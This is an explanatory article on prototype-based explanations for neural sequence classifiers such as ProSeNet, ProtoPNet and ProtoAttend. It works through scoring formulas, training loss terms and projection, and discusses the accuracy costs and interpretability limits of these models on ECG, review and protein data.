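# Prototype explanations for sequence models, and why deep encoders weaken them

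## Sequence classifiers and explanation by example

A sequence classifier is a program that takes an ordered list of elements, such as numbers, words or letters, and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. The order matters because rearranging the elements can change what they represent. For example, the voltages recorded during a heartbeat no longer represent a heartbeat if they are shuffled. Most sequence classifiers are now neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, and a reader can tell almost nothing from a network's internal numbers about why it assigned a sequence to a class. One solution is to build the network so that it classifies each input by comparing it with a small set of stored examples, called prototypes, and then to show those prototypes as the reason for the answer.

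Two inputs will serve as running examples. The first is a single heartbeat from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. In a widely used version of the data, each beat is a row of 187 voltage readings covering about a second and a half, and the classifier assigns it to one of five types: normal, atrial premature, premature ventricular contraction, and two kinds of "fusion" beat in which a normal impulse overlaps with another one. The second is an eight-word restaurant review, "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", from *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming and Qu, 2019). The classes are positive and negative, and the paper's model classifies the review as negative.

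### From a sequence to a point in space

A network computes with numbers, so text must first be converted. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which a lookup table turns each word into a vector, a short list of numbers. An encoder then reads the word vectors and produces a new vector, called a hidden state, for each position, so the pizza review yields eight hidden states. Many classifiers condense these into a single vector for the whole review. The heartbeat's voltages are already numbers, but Zhang, Gao and Ma (2023), in *Learning to Select Prototypical Parts for Interpretable Sequential Data Modeling*, first pass a filter ten readings wide along the heartbeat and treat the resulting segments as their smallest units.

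The encoder is the part of the network that turns a raw sequence into one or more vectors, called embeddings. An embedding with 40 entries is a point in a 40-dimensional space, called the latent space. Training moves these points until sequences of the same class tend to lie close together.

Why not compare the raw sequences? Subtract one heartbeat from another, reading by reading, and a beat that starts a few hundredths of a second late will look very different from its twin. "The waiter took an hour" has no word in common with the pizza review and makes the same complaint. A good encoder removes differences like these. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that this amounts to learning a new distance on the original inputs. Write φ for the encoder, and the distance between two sequences becomes

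d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂,

the ordinary straight-line distance between their embeddings. Any difference that φ has learned to discard counts for nothing, and a difference it has learned to amplify may count for a great deal. Nobody writes that rule down. It sits in the encoder's weights.

Encoders for sequences come in three main families.

A recurrent encoder reads a sequence one element at a time. At step t, it combines the new element xₜ with its previous state to compute a new state, hₜ = g(xₜ, hₜ₋₁). The common variants, LSTM and GRU, add gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. Ming and Qu use the state after the last step as the embedding of the whole sequence, so in the pizza review, the vector computed at "slow" has to contain any remaining information about "pizza".

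A convolutional encoder slides short filters along the sequence. Each output of the first layer depends on a few neighbouring readings, and each further layer combines neighbouring outputs, so deeper units depend on longer stretches of the input. *ECG Heartbeat Classification* (Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh, 2018) used a deep convolutional network on the five heartbeat classes and reached an average accuracy of 93.4%.

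A transformer passes information directly between positions through self-attention. For each position, it computes weights for the other available positions as softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q and K hold learned "query" and "key" vectors of length d and the softmax makes the weights sum to one. The position's new vector is a weighted average of what the others contribute. In models that generate text, each token (a word or piece of a word) receives information only from earlier tokens, while transformers built for classification usually use context from both directions.

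In all three families, the vector for one position also carries information from other positions. This makes it harder for a person to trace a match between two vectors back to particular words or parts of the waveform.

### Reasoning from past cases

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by using known solutions to similar past problems. Ming and Qu give the examples of a physician who diagnoses from experience with past patients and a mechanic who recalls other cars with the same symptoms. The physician example has some support in psychology. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, review proposals that doctors remember diseases as prototypes, as individual patients they have seen, or as scripts of how an illness arises and develops. They find some evidence for more than one of these and think it likely that several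 coexist in the same physician.

A nearest neighbour classifier keeps the entire training set and gives each new case the most common label among the k closest training cases. In its traditional form it needs no training. A prototype classifier instead learns a small number of representatives and compares new inputs only with those. An early version, learning vector quantization, moves the nearest prototype towards a training example when their classes agree and away from it when they differ.

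Rudin and colleagues give two reasons to prefer prototypes to nearest neighbours. Searching a whole training set is slow, and the nearest neighbour may be an unusual example that represents its class badly. For the heartbeat data, Zhang and colleagues list 109,446 beats across the five classes, whereas a prototype model might keep a few dozen prototypes. Ming and Qu see a further benefit in the small number, because an expert can look through all the prototypes and revise any that seem wrong. With nearest neighbours, the expert would have to look through the training data itself. However, a learned prototype vector may not match the embedding of any real sequence, unlike a nearest neighbour, which is always a real training example.

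Explanation by example is appealing in medicine because a clinician can look up the cases behind a prediction and disagree with the model. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) sketches a survival model that rates a patient as intermediate risk because the patient resembles two stored cases, one with short survival and one with moderate survival.

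The word "prototype" can be confusing because it has another meaning in few-shot learning, where a model must learn a class from a handful of examples. There it often means the average of those examples' embeddings, which is not meant for people to inspect.

### Explanations inside and outside the computation

Post-hoc methods, which explain a neural network after it has been trained, are more common. The best known is the saliency map, which gives every input feature an importance score. It might colour the tall central spike red on the heartbeat, or the word "slow" on the review. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) lists the usual ways to compute these scores. Some methods use gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to a small change in each feature. Others change the rules for passing a signal back through the network, or fit a simple model that approximates the network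 near one input.

The concern with post-hoc explanations is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually determined the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some existing saliency methods were independent of both the model and the process that generated the data. They compare the results to edge detection, which finds the outlines in a picture without a trained model. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) adds that importance measures claimed to be faithful often disagree with one another, and that their faithfulness varies with the task and the model. Post-hoc methods do have the advantage of working on existing networks.

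A built-in explanation is a step of the computation. In a prototype model, the last layer weighs and adds up similarity scores to reach its answer, and those same scores serve as the explanation. The explanation therefore can't differ from the computation, as a separately produced one could. This advantage covers only the steps from the similarity scores onward, because the encoder that placed two sequences close together is as opaque as any other deep network.

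Attention weights are also part of the network's own computation, but researchers have long disputed whether they explain its predictions. Jain and Wallace trained recurrent classifiers with attention and compared the weights with gradient-based importance. On film reviews, the rank correlation averaged about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. They could also find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, replacing weights that stressed "waste" with weights that stressed "was" left the output at 0.01. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, the correlation on the same film reviews rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the low correlation comes partly from the encoder mixing information between words, which may be just as much of a problem for prototype models.

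Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one, and that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them. They then used attention weights to guide a simpler model that processes words one at a time. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.905, uniform weights 0.863, and weights from a rival model trained to attend elsewhere 0.700. So the original weights carried information about which words mattered in the film reviews, but on one of the medical datasets the rival's weights did just as well. More recently, Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, pushed 16–24% more attention onto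 punctuation and small grammatical words in several language models of up to about three billion parameters, and found no overall benefit.

Even a faithful attention map would give a narrower explanation than a prototype does. It shows which parts of the input received weight, but, as *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out, it does not supply a past case that those parts resemble.

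### From recipes to birds to heartbeats

The modern line of prototype models starts outside deep learning, with *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015; first presented in 2014). The model sorts data into clusters and describes each cluster by a prototype, the real observation that best represents it, and a "subspace", the features that matter for membership. In a collection of recipes, it found a chili cluster whose prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose subspace was beer, chili powder and tomato.

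Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could use the output. Twenty-four participants saw the ingredients of unnamed recipes and assigned each recipe to a cluster. They were right 85.9% of the time when each cluster was represented by its prototype's ingredients, and 71.3% of the time when it was represented by a list of top ingredients from a standard topic model. However, they did not report preferring the prototypes. Participants saw the prototypes without their subspaces, the feature lists that state in what respect two recipes are alike, so the result supports showing whole examples but does not test the value of the feature lists.

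Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, applied the idea to a neural network. Their encoder compresses a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit to 40 numbers, a prototype layer computes the squared distance from that point to each of 15 learned prototypes, and a final layer turns weighted sums of the distances into class probabilities. A decoder, trained along with the rest, converts each prototype into an image. Accuracy on the test digits was 99.22%, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar size, so the prototypes barely reduced accuracy on this easy task. However, this method lost the subspace, because the 40 coordinates of the latent space don't have names as ingredients do.

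Li and colleagues compared whole images, which works for centred digits but little else. Different parts of a photograph can resemble different known images, so Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet, which compares patches. It learns ten prototypical parts for each of 200 bird species and scores how strongly each part appears anywhere in a new photograph. In their worked example, a picture of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against the head of a clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Chen and colleagues also dropped the decoder, which had failed to produce realistic pictures from natural photographs, and tied every prototype to a patch of a real training image.

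Ming and Qu brought the approach to sequences in 2019 with ProSeNet, which puts a recurrent encoder in front of the prototype layer. It compares whole sequences, as Li and colleagues had compared whole images. Later work has followed ProtoPNet in comparing parts. For example, *ProtoTSNet* (2025) matches subsequences of a time series with prototypical parts from the training data. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) still cites ProSeNet as a representative prototype model.

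Four collections of data recur in this work:

- MIT-BIH is an arrhythmia database from which researchers cut the single heartbeats described above; about 83% of them are normal and fewer than 1% belong to the rarest class, so a classifier that always answered "normal" would look deceptively good.
- PTB-XL holds some 21,800 clinical ECGs, each ten seconds long and recorded from twelve leads at once, with diagnostic labels.
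- The Yelp data are customer reviews of restaurants and other businesses with star ratings, which researchers often reduce to positive and negative.
- UniProtKB is a public database of proteins, each written as a string of letters that stand for amino acids, and a typical task is to predict the family a protein belongs to.

These materials differ in how much a layperson can check. Anyone can judge whether two restaurant reviews are alike, but comparing two heartbeats requires a cardiologist, and even experts may be unable to compare two strings of amino acids without further tools.

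Even with photographs, a viewer can see that two patches look alike without knowing why the network matched them. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) show a ProtoPNet prototype from a white pelican next to a matching patch from a new picture. The two look alike, but a viewer cannot tell whether the match rests on the white neck, the colour of the beak or its shape. In another pair, the prototype comes from a spotted catbird and the colours plainly differ, but the network scores the patches as similar. By altering the picture one property at a time, they found that the dotted texture mattered and the hue did not. A viewer who took the prototype to mean "something green" would have been wrong about the model.

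When a model's prediction is explained by showing a similar example, a person may not be able to see in what respect the two are alike. If the examples are heartbeats or proteins, the person may not have even a wrong guess that could be corrected.

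## How a prototype model scores a sequence

ProSeNet, the recurrent model that Ming and Qu introduced in 2019, needs only a few lines of arithmetic once its encoder has read a sequence. The encoder outputs its last hidden state, a vector e. The model also stores k prototypes, p₁ to pₖ, which are vectors of the same length as e, and it computes the squared distance from e to each of them:

dᵢ² = ‖e − pᵢ‖₂².

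It turns every distance into a similarity score,

aᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²),

and adds up the scores separately for each class. A weight matrix W, with one row per class and one column per prototype, determines how much each similarity counts. The total for class c, known as its logit, is

z_c = W_c1 a₁ + W_c2 a₂ + … + W_ck aₖ, where no weight is below zero.

A softmax then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum over all classes, which gives probabilities that add up to one.

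### Why the formulas take this form

A model can be accurate without these formulas. The digit classifier of Li and colleagues feeds the squared distances directly into its output layer and works well, but its weights are hard to interpret. One of its prototypes looks like an 8 and has a weight of −20.45 for the class "8". When an image is far from that prototype, multiplying the large distance by −20.45 sharply lowers the score for "8". The network recognises a 6 mainly because the scores for the other digits fall further than the score for "6". Another prototype looks like a 2, but its weights are −2.69 for "2", −4.82 for "7" and −4.14 for "8", so its appearance would mislead a viewer about its role.

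The exponential in ProSeNet converts distance into similarity, so closer prototypes score higher. A prototype that coincides with e scores 1, one at a distance of 1 scores 0.37, and one at a distance of 2 scores 0.02. Distant prototypes therefore contribute almost nothing to the sum.

Because the weights can't be negative, a prototype either raises a class's logit or leaves it unchanged. The formula also has no constant term, which would favor some classes regardless of the prototypes. *Interpreting Convolutional Sequence Model by Learning Local Prototypes with Adaptation Regularization* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adopted both restrictions for a convolutional relative of ProSeNet that compares short segments. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) applies the same restrictions to photographs, so that each logit is an exact sum of supporting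 evidence.

The prototypes' contributions add up in the logits but not in the probabilities, because the softmax makes each class's probability depend on all the logits. A prototype that raises the positive logit therefore also lowers the probability of "negative". If a sequence is far from every prototype, all the logits are close to zero and the classes are almost equally likely, at about 20% each for the five heartbeat types. This would be a useful warning that nothing matched, unless the encoder places an unfamiliar heartbeat close to a prototype.

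Similarity scores are comparable only within one trained model, and a score of 0.69 does not mean "69% alike". In ProSeNet, that score corresponds to a distance of 0.61. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) uses exp(−d/10), so the same score corresponds to a distance of 3.7.

### The pizza review, worked through

For "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", Ming and Qu list two prototypes as the explanation. The closer one has a similarity of 0.69 and a weight of 2.1 for the negative class, and the farther one has a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1. The paper does not give the distances, the total or the resulting probability, but readers can estimate them from these four rounded numbers.

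Taking the logarithm undoes the exponential. The squared distances are −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37 and −ln 0.30 ≈ 1.20, so the prototypes lie about 0.61 and 1.10 away from the review. Their contributions to the negative logit are

2.1 × 0.69 ≈ 1.45 and 1.1 × 0.30 = 0.33,

which add up to about 1.78. If no other prototype contributed anything to either class, the positive logit would be zero, and the probability of "negative" would be

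exp(1.78) / (exp(1.78) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.86.

The closer prototype supplies about four fifths of the listed evidence, partly because it is closer and partly because its weight is nearly twice as large. A reader needs to know both similarity and weight, because a prototype hardly affects the answer if either is very small, even when the other is large.

The figure of 0.86 holds only if nothing else contributes, but the model has other prototypes. If some of them favoured the positive class and added 0.5 to its logit, the probability of "negative" would drop to about 0.78.

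### What training has to achieve

The prototypes start as arbitrary vectors, and training adjusts them together with the encoder and the weights. If the only goal were to classify correctly, nothing would stop the prototypes from ending up far from all real data or on top of one another. Ming and Qu therefore minimise a sum of five terms:

Loss = CE + λ_c R_c + λ_e R_e + λ_d R_d + λ_l ‖W‖₁.

The developer picks the λs to set the importance of each term. When Ni and colleagues reran ProSeNet, they used 0.1 for both clustering (R_c) and evidence (R_e), 0.01 for diversity (R_d) and 0.001 for sparsity (the last term).

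CE is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error:

CE = −Σₓ log P(correct class of x).

The model gives the correct class a probability of 0.86, so the pizza review would add about 0.16 to this sum. If the review were labeled "positive", it would add about 1.9. This sum is the only one of the five terms that uses the labels. Without it, the prototypes might still end up among the training sequences, but they would have no connection to the classes, and the sparsity term would shrink every weight to zero.

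The clustering term looks at each training sequence and measures how far away its nearest prototype is:

R_c = Σₓ minᵢ ‖e(x) − pᵢ‖₂².

The evidence term looks at each prototype and measures how far away its nearest training sequence is:

R_e = Σᵢ minₓ ‖pᵢ − e(x)‖₂².

The formulas for the evidence and clustering terms are almost mirror images, but they prevent different failures. If all the prototypes sat on one review, the evidence term would be zero because every prototype would match a real sequence perfectly, but the clustering term would be large because most reviews would have no prototype nearby. If the prototypes covered the reviews well except for one stray prototype that resembled none of them, the evidence term would penalise the stray, while the clustering term would barely change.

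Li and colleagues, who introduced both terms, tested them on pictures of cars seen from eleven angles. Without the evidence term, the decoded prototypes did not look like real cars. Without the clustering term, the prototypes left parts of the data unrepresented, and some resembled each other. Searching the full training set for the nearest example at every step would be slow, so they searched only the current random batch.

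ProSeNet uses projection instead of a decoder. Every four epochs (passes through the training data), it replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest real training sequence. The evidence term keeps this change small. Ni and colleagues measured the effect of removing this term in their segment-based model, which uses close equivalents of the clustering, evidence and diversity terms. The PTB dataset in their test contains 14,552 ECG signals, either normal or from patients with a heart attack, and is separate from PTB-XL.

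| Term removed | MIT-BIH heartbeats | PTB heartbeats | UniProtKB proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| Clustering | 97.6% | 96.5% | 95.9% |
| Evidence | 73.3% | 84.6% | 76.0% |
| Diversity | 97.5% | 96.3% | 94.1% |

The 73.3% accuracy on MIT-BIH is lower than the roughly 83% a program would get by always answering "normal". Ni and colleagues attribute the sharp drop to projection, which moved prototypes that had never come close to any real segment. They project once, after training, whereas ProSeNet projects during training and then has time to adjust, so its accuracy might drop less.

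### Duplicates and surplus weights

The diversity term penalises pairs of prototypes that lie closer together than a threshold d_min:

R_d = Σ_{i<j} max(0, d_min − ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖₂)².

Ming and Qu set the threshold to 1 or 2, so the penalty stops applying to two prototypes once their similarity score is below 0.37 or 0.02, respectively. They report that duplicates start to appear once k exceeds two or three times the number of classes. When they trained without the diversity term, some rows in their heatmap of the prototypes were almost identical.

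The classification error doesn't remove duplicate prototypes because they needn't reduce accuracy. A model with two copies of the closer pizza prototype could give each a weight of 1.05 instead of 2.1 and produce exactly the same output. The sparsity term would also be the same, because the weights still add up to 2.1. But the explanation would list the same reason twice, each time at half its strength, and might leave out a different reason to make room.

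Researchers still disagree about whether a penalty of this kind is enough. *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes* (2019) added one to the model of Li and colleagues and tested it on ECG recordings of slow heart rhythms in newborns, with three classes and ten prototypes. Accuracy rose from 92.1% to 93.1% and the prototypes became more varied, although a very strong penalty made them bunch together again. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) argues that in image models the classification error systematically outweighs such soft penalties, so several prototypes still end up on the same region of the image.

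Ni and colleagues' model also learns near-duplicate prototypes. On Amazon reviews, its ten strongest positive prototypes include both "very pleased with" and "i am very pleased with". The penalty may not apply to this pair, because the model groups segments by length and compares prototypes only within a group.

The last term, ‖W‖₁, is the sum of all the weights, and penalising it drives unneeded weights to zero. It also makes the weights easier to interpret. If a prototype's weight rises by the same amount for every class, all the logits rise by that amount and the softmax gives the same probabilities. Weights of 2.1 for "negative" and 0 for "positive" are equivalent to weights of 5.1 and 3.0, but a reader would think the second pair meant the prototype supported both classes. The penalty favours the smaller pair, so with two classes, a fully trained model should have no prototype that supports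 both.

The segment-based model of Ni and colleagues lacks this term, and their examples show the effect. The prototype "service was great" has a weight of 0.76 for positive reviews and 0.27 for negative ones. Subtracting 0.27 from both would leave every prediction unchanged, and great service would no longer appear to count towards a negative review.

### How many prototypes

The developer has to choose k, the number of prototypes, before training. Ming and Qu tried a range of values and found that accuracy rose with k until it leveled off, near 40 on the Yelp reviews and near 100 on the UniProtKB proteins. The protein data cover 100 families, so that is about one prototype per family. For the heartbeats, they started with 30 prototypes and ended with 23.

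Hong and colleagues object that ProSeNet needs hundreds of prototypes for reliable performance, too many for a person to look through. The curves from 2019 suggest fewer, but Ming and Qu used only reviews shorter than 25 words. Ni and colleagues, whose reviews had 30 to 50 words, gave ProSeNet 150 prototypes for two classes and 200 for five. Longer texts can be good or bad in more ways, so they probably need more prototypes.

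Comparing segments instead of whole sequences does not necessarily reduce the number of prototypes. The segment-based model's accuracy levelled off at about 10 prototypes per class on the heartbeats (50 in total) and 5 per class on the proteins (500 in total).

A larger k also makes each explanation less complete. An explanation usually lists only the top two or three prototypes, so as k grows, more of the sum can come from prototypes that aren't listed.

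### How much accuracy the prototypes cost

Ming and Qu compared ProSeNet with a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sequence in both directions and has no prototypes. Later, Ni and colleagues repeated the comparison with a bidirectional LSTM, and Zhang and colleagues repeated it with an ordinary one.

| Data | ProSeNet | LSTM baseline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH heartbeats | 97.7% | 98.0% | Ming and Qu |
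| MIT-BIH heartbeats | 95.9% | 97.2% | Ni and colleagues |
| MIT-BIH heartbeats | 97.8% | 98.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| UniProtKB proteins | 97.0% | 97.4% | Ming and Qu |
| UniProtKB proteins | 96.0% | 97.3% | Ni and colleagues |
| PDB proteins | 48.9% | 52.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Yelp, two classes | 95.5% | 95.7% | Ming and Qu |
| Yelp, two classes | 96.4% | 96.3% | Ni and colleagues |
| Yelp, two classes | 95.7% | 95.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
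| SNLI sentence pairs | 74.1% | 78.6% | Zhang and colleagues |

PDB is another protein collection, and SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

In the original results, using prototypes lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In the reruns, ProSeNet did at least as well as the baseline on restaurant reviews, but the losses were larger on other tasks. On heartbeats, Ni and colleagues measured an error rate of about 4.1% with prototypes, nearly half again as high as the 2.8% without them. The 4.5-point drop on SNLI may be related to the task, since the relation between two sentences is harder to capture by similarity to a stored example than the sentiment of a review.

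Overall accuracy can also hide how well a model classifies rare heartbeats. Ming and Qu give averages in which all five types count equally. ProSeNet's recall (the share of each type that it finds) was 92.6%, against 89.3% for the baseline. Its precision (the share of its answers that are right) was 85.0%, against 90.0%. It caught more of the rare beats but raised more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues instead found slightly higher precision and slightly lower recall than the baseline.

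Some of these differences may come from the difficulty of rebuilding the model. Zhang and colleagues note that the original code is not public, and they adapted an unofficial version, rgmyr's *TensorFlow-ProSeNet*. rgmyr reports trouble with the same heartbeats: whatever the settings, the weights drifted towards a state in which every prototype supported only "normal". With no negative weights and no constant term, a model in that state can't predict anything else. Zhang and colleagues evidently avoided this collapse, given their 97.8%, but their version often failed when they tried to give the rare classes more weight in training.

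### What the explanation covers

The explanation gives the exact contribution of each prototype on the list. For example, the closer prototype added 2.1 × 0.69 to the pizza review's negative logit. The full explanation is the sum of the contributions from all k prototypes.

A short list of the top prototypes may not be enough to determine the predicted class. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, using image models whose last step is the same kind of weighted sum. In their worked example, a network with five prototypes classifies a bird as a royal penguin, with a score of 115 against 47 for emperor penguin. The top prototype is a royal beak, with a similarity of 8. A second bird has the same top prototype with the same similarity, so an explanation that lists only the top prototype is identical for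 both birds. But the second bird also has similarities of 6 and 7 to two emperor prototypes, and the network classifies it as an emperor penguin, by 137 to 115.

They then counted how many of the top similarities a reader would need before the prediction was guaranteed. The average was about 9 for handwritten digits, 25 for cars and 239 for 200 species of birds. This test is strict because it allows every unlisted similarity to be as high as the lowest one listed, including in combinations that no real picture would produce. An explanation can fail it and still include the evidence that mattered most. The pizza example would probably fail too. If its list shows the two most similar prototypes, the others may have similarities of up to 0.30, and six of them at that level, each with a weight of 1 for "positive", would together exceed the 1.78.

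Listing all the prototypes would solve this problem but make the explanation long, and it would not explain the similarities themselves. The 0.69 comes from a sum of squared differences over all the entries of two vectors, and one large difference or dozens of small ones could produce the same sum of 0.37. A score of 0.69 doesn't show whether the review and the prototype are close because both complain about slow service, because both turn from praise to blame, or merely because both are negative.

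*Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework* (2026) acknowledges this limit for a newer time-series model, whose feature extraction remains implicit. Zhang and colleagues add that encoding a whole sequence at once inevitably mixes in irrelevant or conflicting elements. In the pizza review, the similarity score does not separate the praise for the pizza from the complaint about the service.

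## Tying a prototype to a readable example

In Ming and Qu's restaurant-review model, a prototype is a list of 100 numbers. The scoring formula works whether or not those numbers correspond to a readable review. The developer therefore has to connect each prototype to something a person can look at, and the value of the explanation depends on how closely the two match.

### Decoding the vector

The decoder in the digit classifier of Li and colleagues learns to turn embeddings back into images because the loss includes the reconstruction error:

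R = (1/n) Σₓ ‖g(f(x)) − x‖₂²,

where f is the encoder and g the decoder. After training, g can turn any point in the latent space into a picture, including a prototype that coincides with no training image. The average error on the training digits was 4.22, which works out at about 0.07 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

A decoder has the advantage of displaying the stored vector itself rather than a neighbour. However, it plays no part in the classification, which depends only on distances in the latent space. Li and colleagues rely on the decoder g being continuous, so that very close vectors produce similar pictures. But two vectors can decode to nearly the same picture and still be far apart in the latent space.

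Decoded prototypes also lose detail. In the car data, where the classes are viewing angles, every decoded prototype had the same "average" colour, and the clothing prototypes lost stripes and collars. Li and colleagues infer that the network had learned to treat these details as unimportant. The clustering term alone could also cause this loss, because the point with the smallest total squared distance to a group of embeddings is their average.

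The newborn ECG model in *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*, by Gee and colleagues (2019), has the same design. They cut 15-second clips from the recordings, centred each on the event of interest, and saved it as a picture of the trace, much as a clinician would see it. Each of the 2,111 clips showed a normal rhythm, mild slowing, or moderate to severe slowing. An encoder and decoder with four layers processed the clips as images.

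Some of the results made medical sense. Early in training, decoded prototypes had the general shape of a normal trace, and long gaps between beats appeared later. In one prototype for the most serious class, the beats spread out gradually, while another contained a single sudden pause, a difference a clinician could name. On one-minute breathing traces, accuracy was 82.3% with a penalty for similar prototypes and 81.4% without it, but the reported spread was almost four points, so this is weak evidence that the penalty improves accuracy.

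Gee and colleagues also report that the decoded traces were almost perfect with few prototypes, but accuracy suffered. Using many prototypes improved accuracy but made the traces noisy. Some of their figures show the nearest real clip for each prototype.

Text is harder to decode than a waveform because a small error in a voltage still gives a valid voltage, while a text decoder has to pick one word from a vocabulary at every position. The Yelp vocabulary has more than 6,000 words. Suppose a prototype lies halfway between the embeddings of "the soup was cold" and "we waited an hour". A decoder that picks the likeliest word separately for each position might produce "we soup was hour". A decoder that takes its earlier words into account would write better English, but some of the sentence would come from general patterns of the language and not from the prototype. Ming and Qu decided against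 a decoder partly because its output might not be meaningful and partly because training one takes a lot of resources.

### Moving the vector to a real example

Projection, ProSeNet's alternative to a decoder, changes the prototype to fit a real example:

pᵢ ← argmin ‖e − pᵢ‖₂, over all e in r(X),

where r is the encoder and r(X) is the set of embeddings of all training sequences. To save computation, Ming and Qu let four epochs pass between projections. During that time, training continues to adjust both the prototypes and the encoder, so a prototype drifts away from its example. The match is exact only if training ends with a projection. The heartbeat model ran for 36 epochs and the protein model for 40, so the schedule would allow this in both cases.

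A developer can easily check the connection by entering the displayed sequence as a new input. The sequence's distance to its own prototype should be zero, and its similarity score should be 1.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024) present PahNet, an ECG model, in *Prototype Learning for Medical Time Series Classification via Human–Machine Collaboration*. It classifies single heartbeats as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers) or other rhythms. Its recurrent encoder takes a weighted average over all time steps and is followed by a prototype layer much like ProSeNet's. In *ProtoECGNet*, Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise PahNet for lacking a projection mechanism, which they say prevents its prototypes from being aligned with real ECG segments.

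The PahNet paper describes such a mechanism, called "reverse mapping." Xie and colleagues write that it associates each prototype with the nearest training sequence. But their formula takes the minimum over prototypes, so it finds the nearest prototype for a given heartbeat rather than the nearest heartbeat for a given prototype. Neither the equations nor the printed algorithm overwrites the prototype vector. The formula may contain a mistake, or the model may look up a real heartbeat for display and continue to compute with the original vector.

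In the second case, the person and the model would be using different prototypes. Suppose the nearest real heartbeat lies 0.6 away from the prototype. PahNet computes similarity as exp(−d), so this heartbeat would score 0.55 against the prototype it is supposed to represent. Another heartbeat, 0.6 away in the opposite direction, would also score 0.55, even though it lies 1.2 away from the displayed heartbeat. The evidence term in PahNet's training shrinks such gaps but doesn't close them.

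### Real examples can still be poor ones

The ProSeNet formula does not use labels, so a prototype that counts strongly towards "negative" could be projected onto a four-star review. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) follows ProtoPNet in searching only the training examples that carry the prototype's label. This prevents the mismatch, but the nearest permitted example may be further away, so projection may change the model more.

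Even an example with the right label may represent its class badly. Song and colleagues asked seven final-year medical students to judge projected prototypes from two models for four ECG diagnoses. One learned its prototypes directly from the PTB-XL labels. The other, ProtoSSL, first learned 1,000 prototypes from unlabelled ECGs and then assigned some of them to diagnoses.

| Students' judgement | Learned from labels | ProtoSSL |
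|---|---|---|
| Prototype is a good example of the diagnosis | 66.4% | 91.4% |
| Prototype and test ECG form a convincing match | 67.9% | 82.9% |

Both models used projection, so every prototype was a real ECG with the right label, but the students still rejected about a third of the first model's prototypes. That model was also slightly more accurate on PTB-XL. Its training may have favoured patterns that separate the classes well but don't look typical to a person. The study included only cases that both models classified correctly, so it did not test how convincing the examples are when a model is wrong.

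Sethi and colleagues' model, ProtoECGNet, covers all 71 PTB-XL labels and alternates between training and projection until its performance stops improving. They had a cardiologist and an internist rate, from 1 to 5, how well its prototypes represented the diagnosis. The cardiologist's ratings averaged 4.29 and the internist's averaged 3.59. Both physicians saw only the prototypes, with no new ECG for comparison.

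Projection also doesn't show why a test example matches a prototype. In one example from Sethi and colleagues, ProtoECGNet correctly links a test ECG to a type of heart attack because about one second of it resembles one second of a training ECG. They write that the match "appears" to come from a raised part of the wave in several chest leads. A cardiologist would find this plausible, but the comparison covered all twelve leads, so other parts of the trace may have contributed.

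### Choosing examples for each input

A model can avoid unreadable prototypes by using real training examples instead of learning prototypes. *ProtoAttend* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) selects these examples separately for each input. It weights candidate examples with the transformer attention formula, taking the query from the input and the keys from the candidates. The network then averages the candidates' value vectors using these weights and classifies the result. The examples with the largest weights serve as the explanation, and they need no projection because they are already real examples.

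However, the network may put weight on real examples that have nothing to do with the input. In one experiment on pictures of clothing, Arık and Pfister trained it only to classify the weighted average correctly. Accuracy reached 94.2%, but when the prediction was right, only about 10% of the weight went to examples of the predicted class, which is no better than random choice among the ten classes. The network could classify sandals correctly by consistently putting weight on trousers, as long as the final layer learned to map trousers to the sandal label. Arık and Pfister solved this by also training the final layer to classify the input's own value vector and an even blend of that vector and the weighted average. The share of weight on the predicted class rose to about 93%, and accuracy did not fall.

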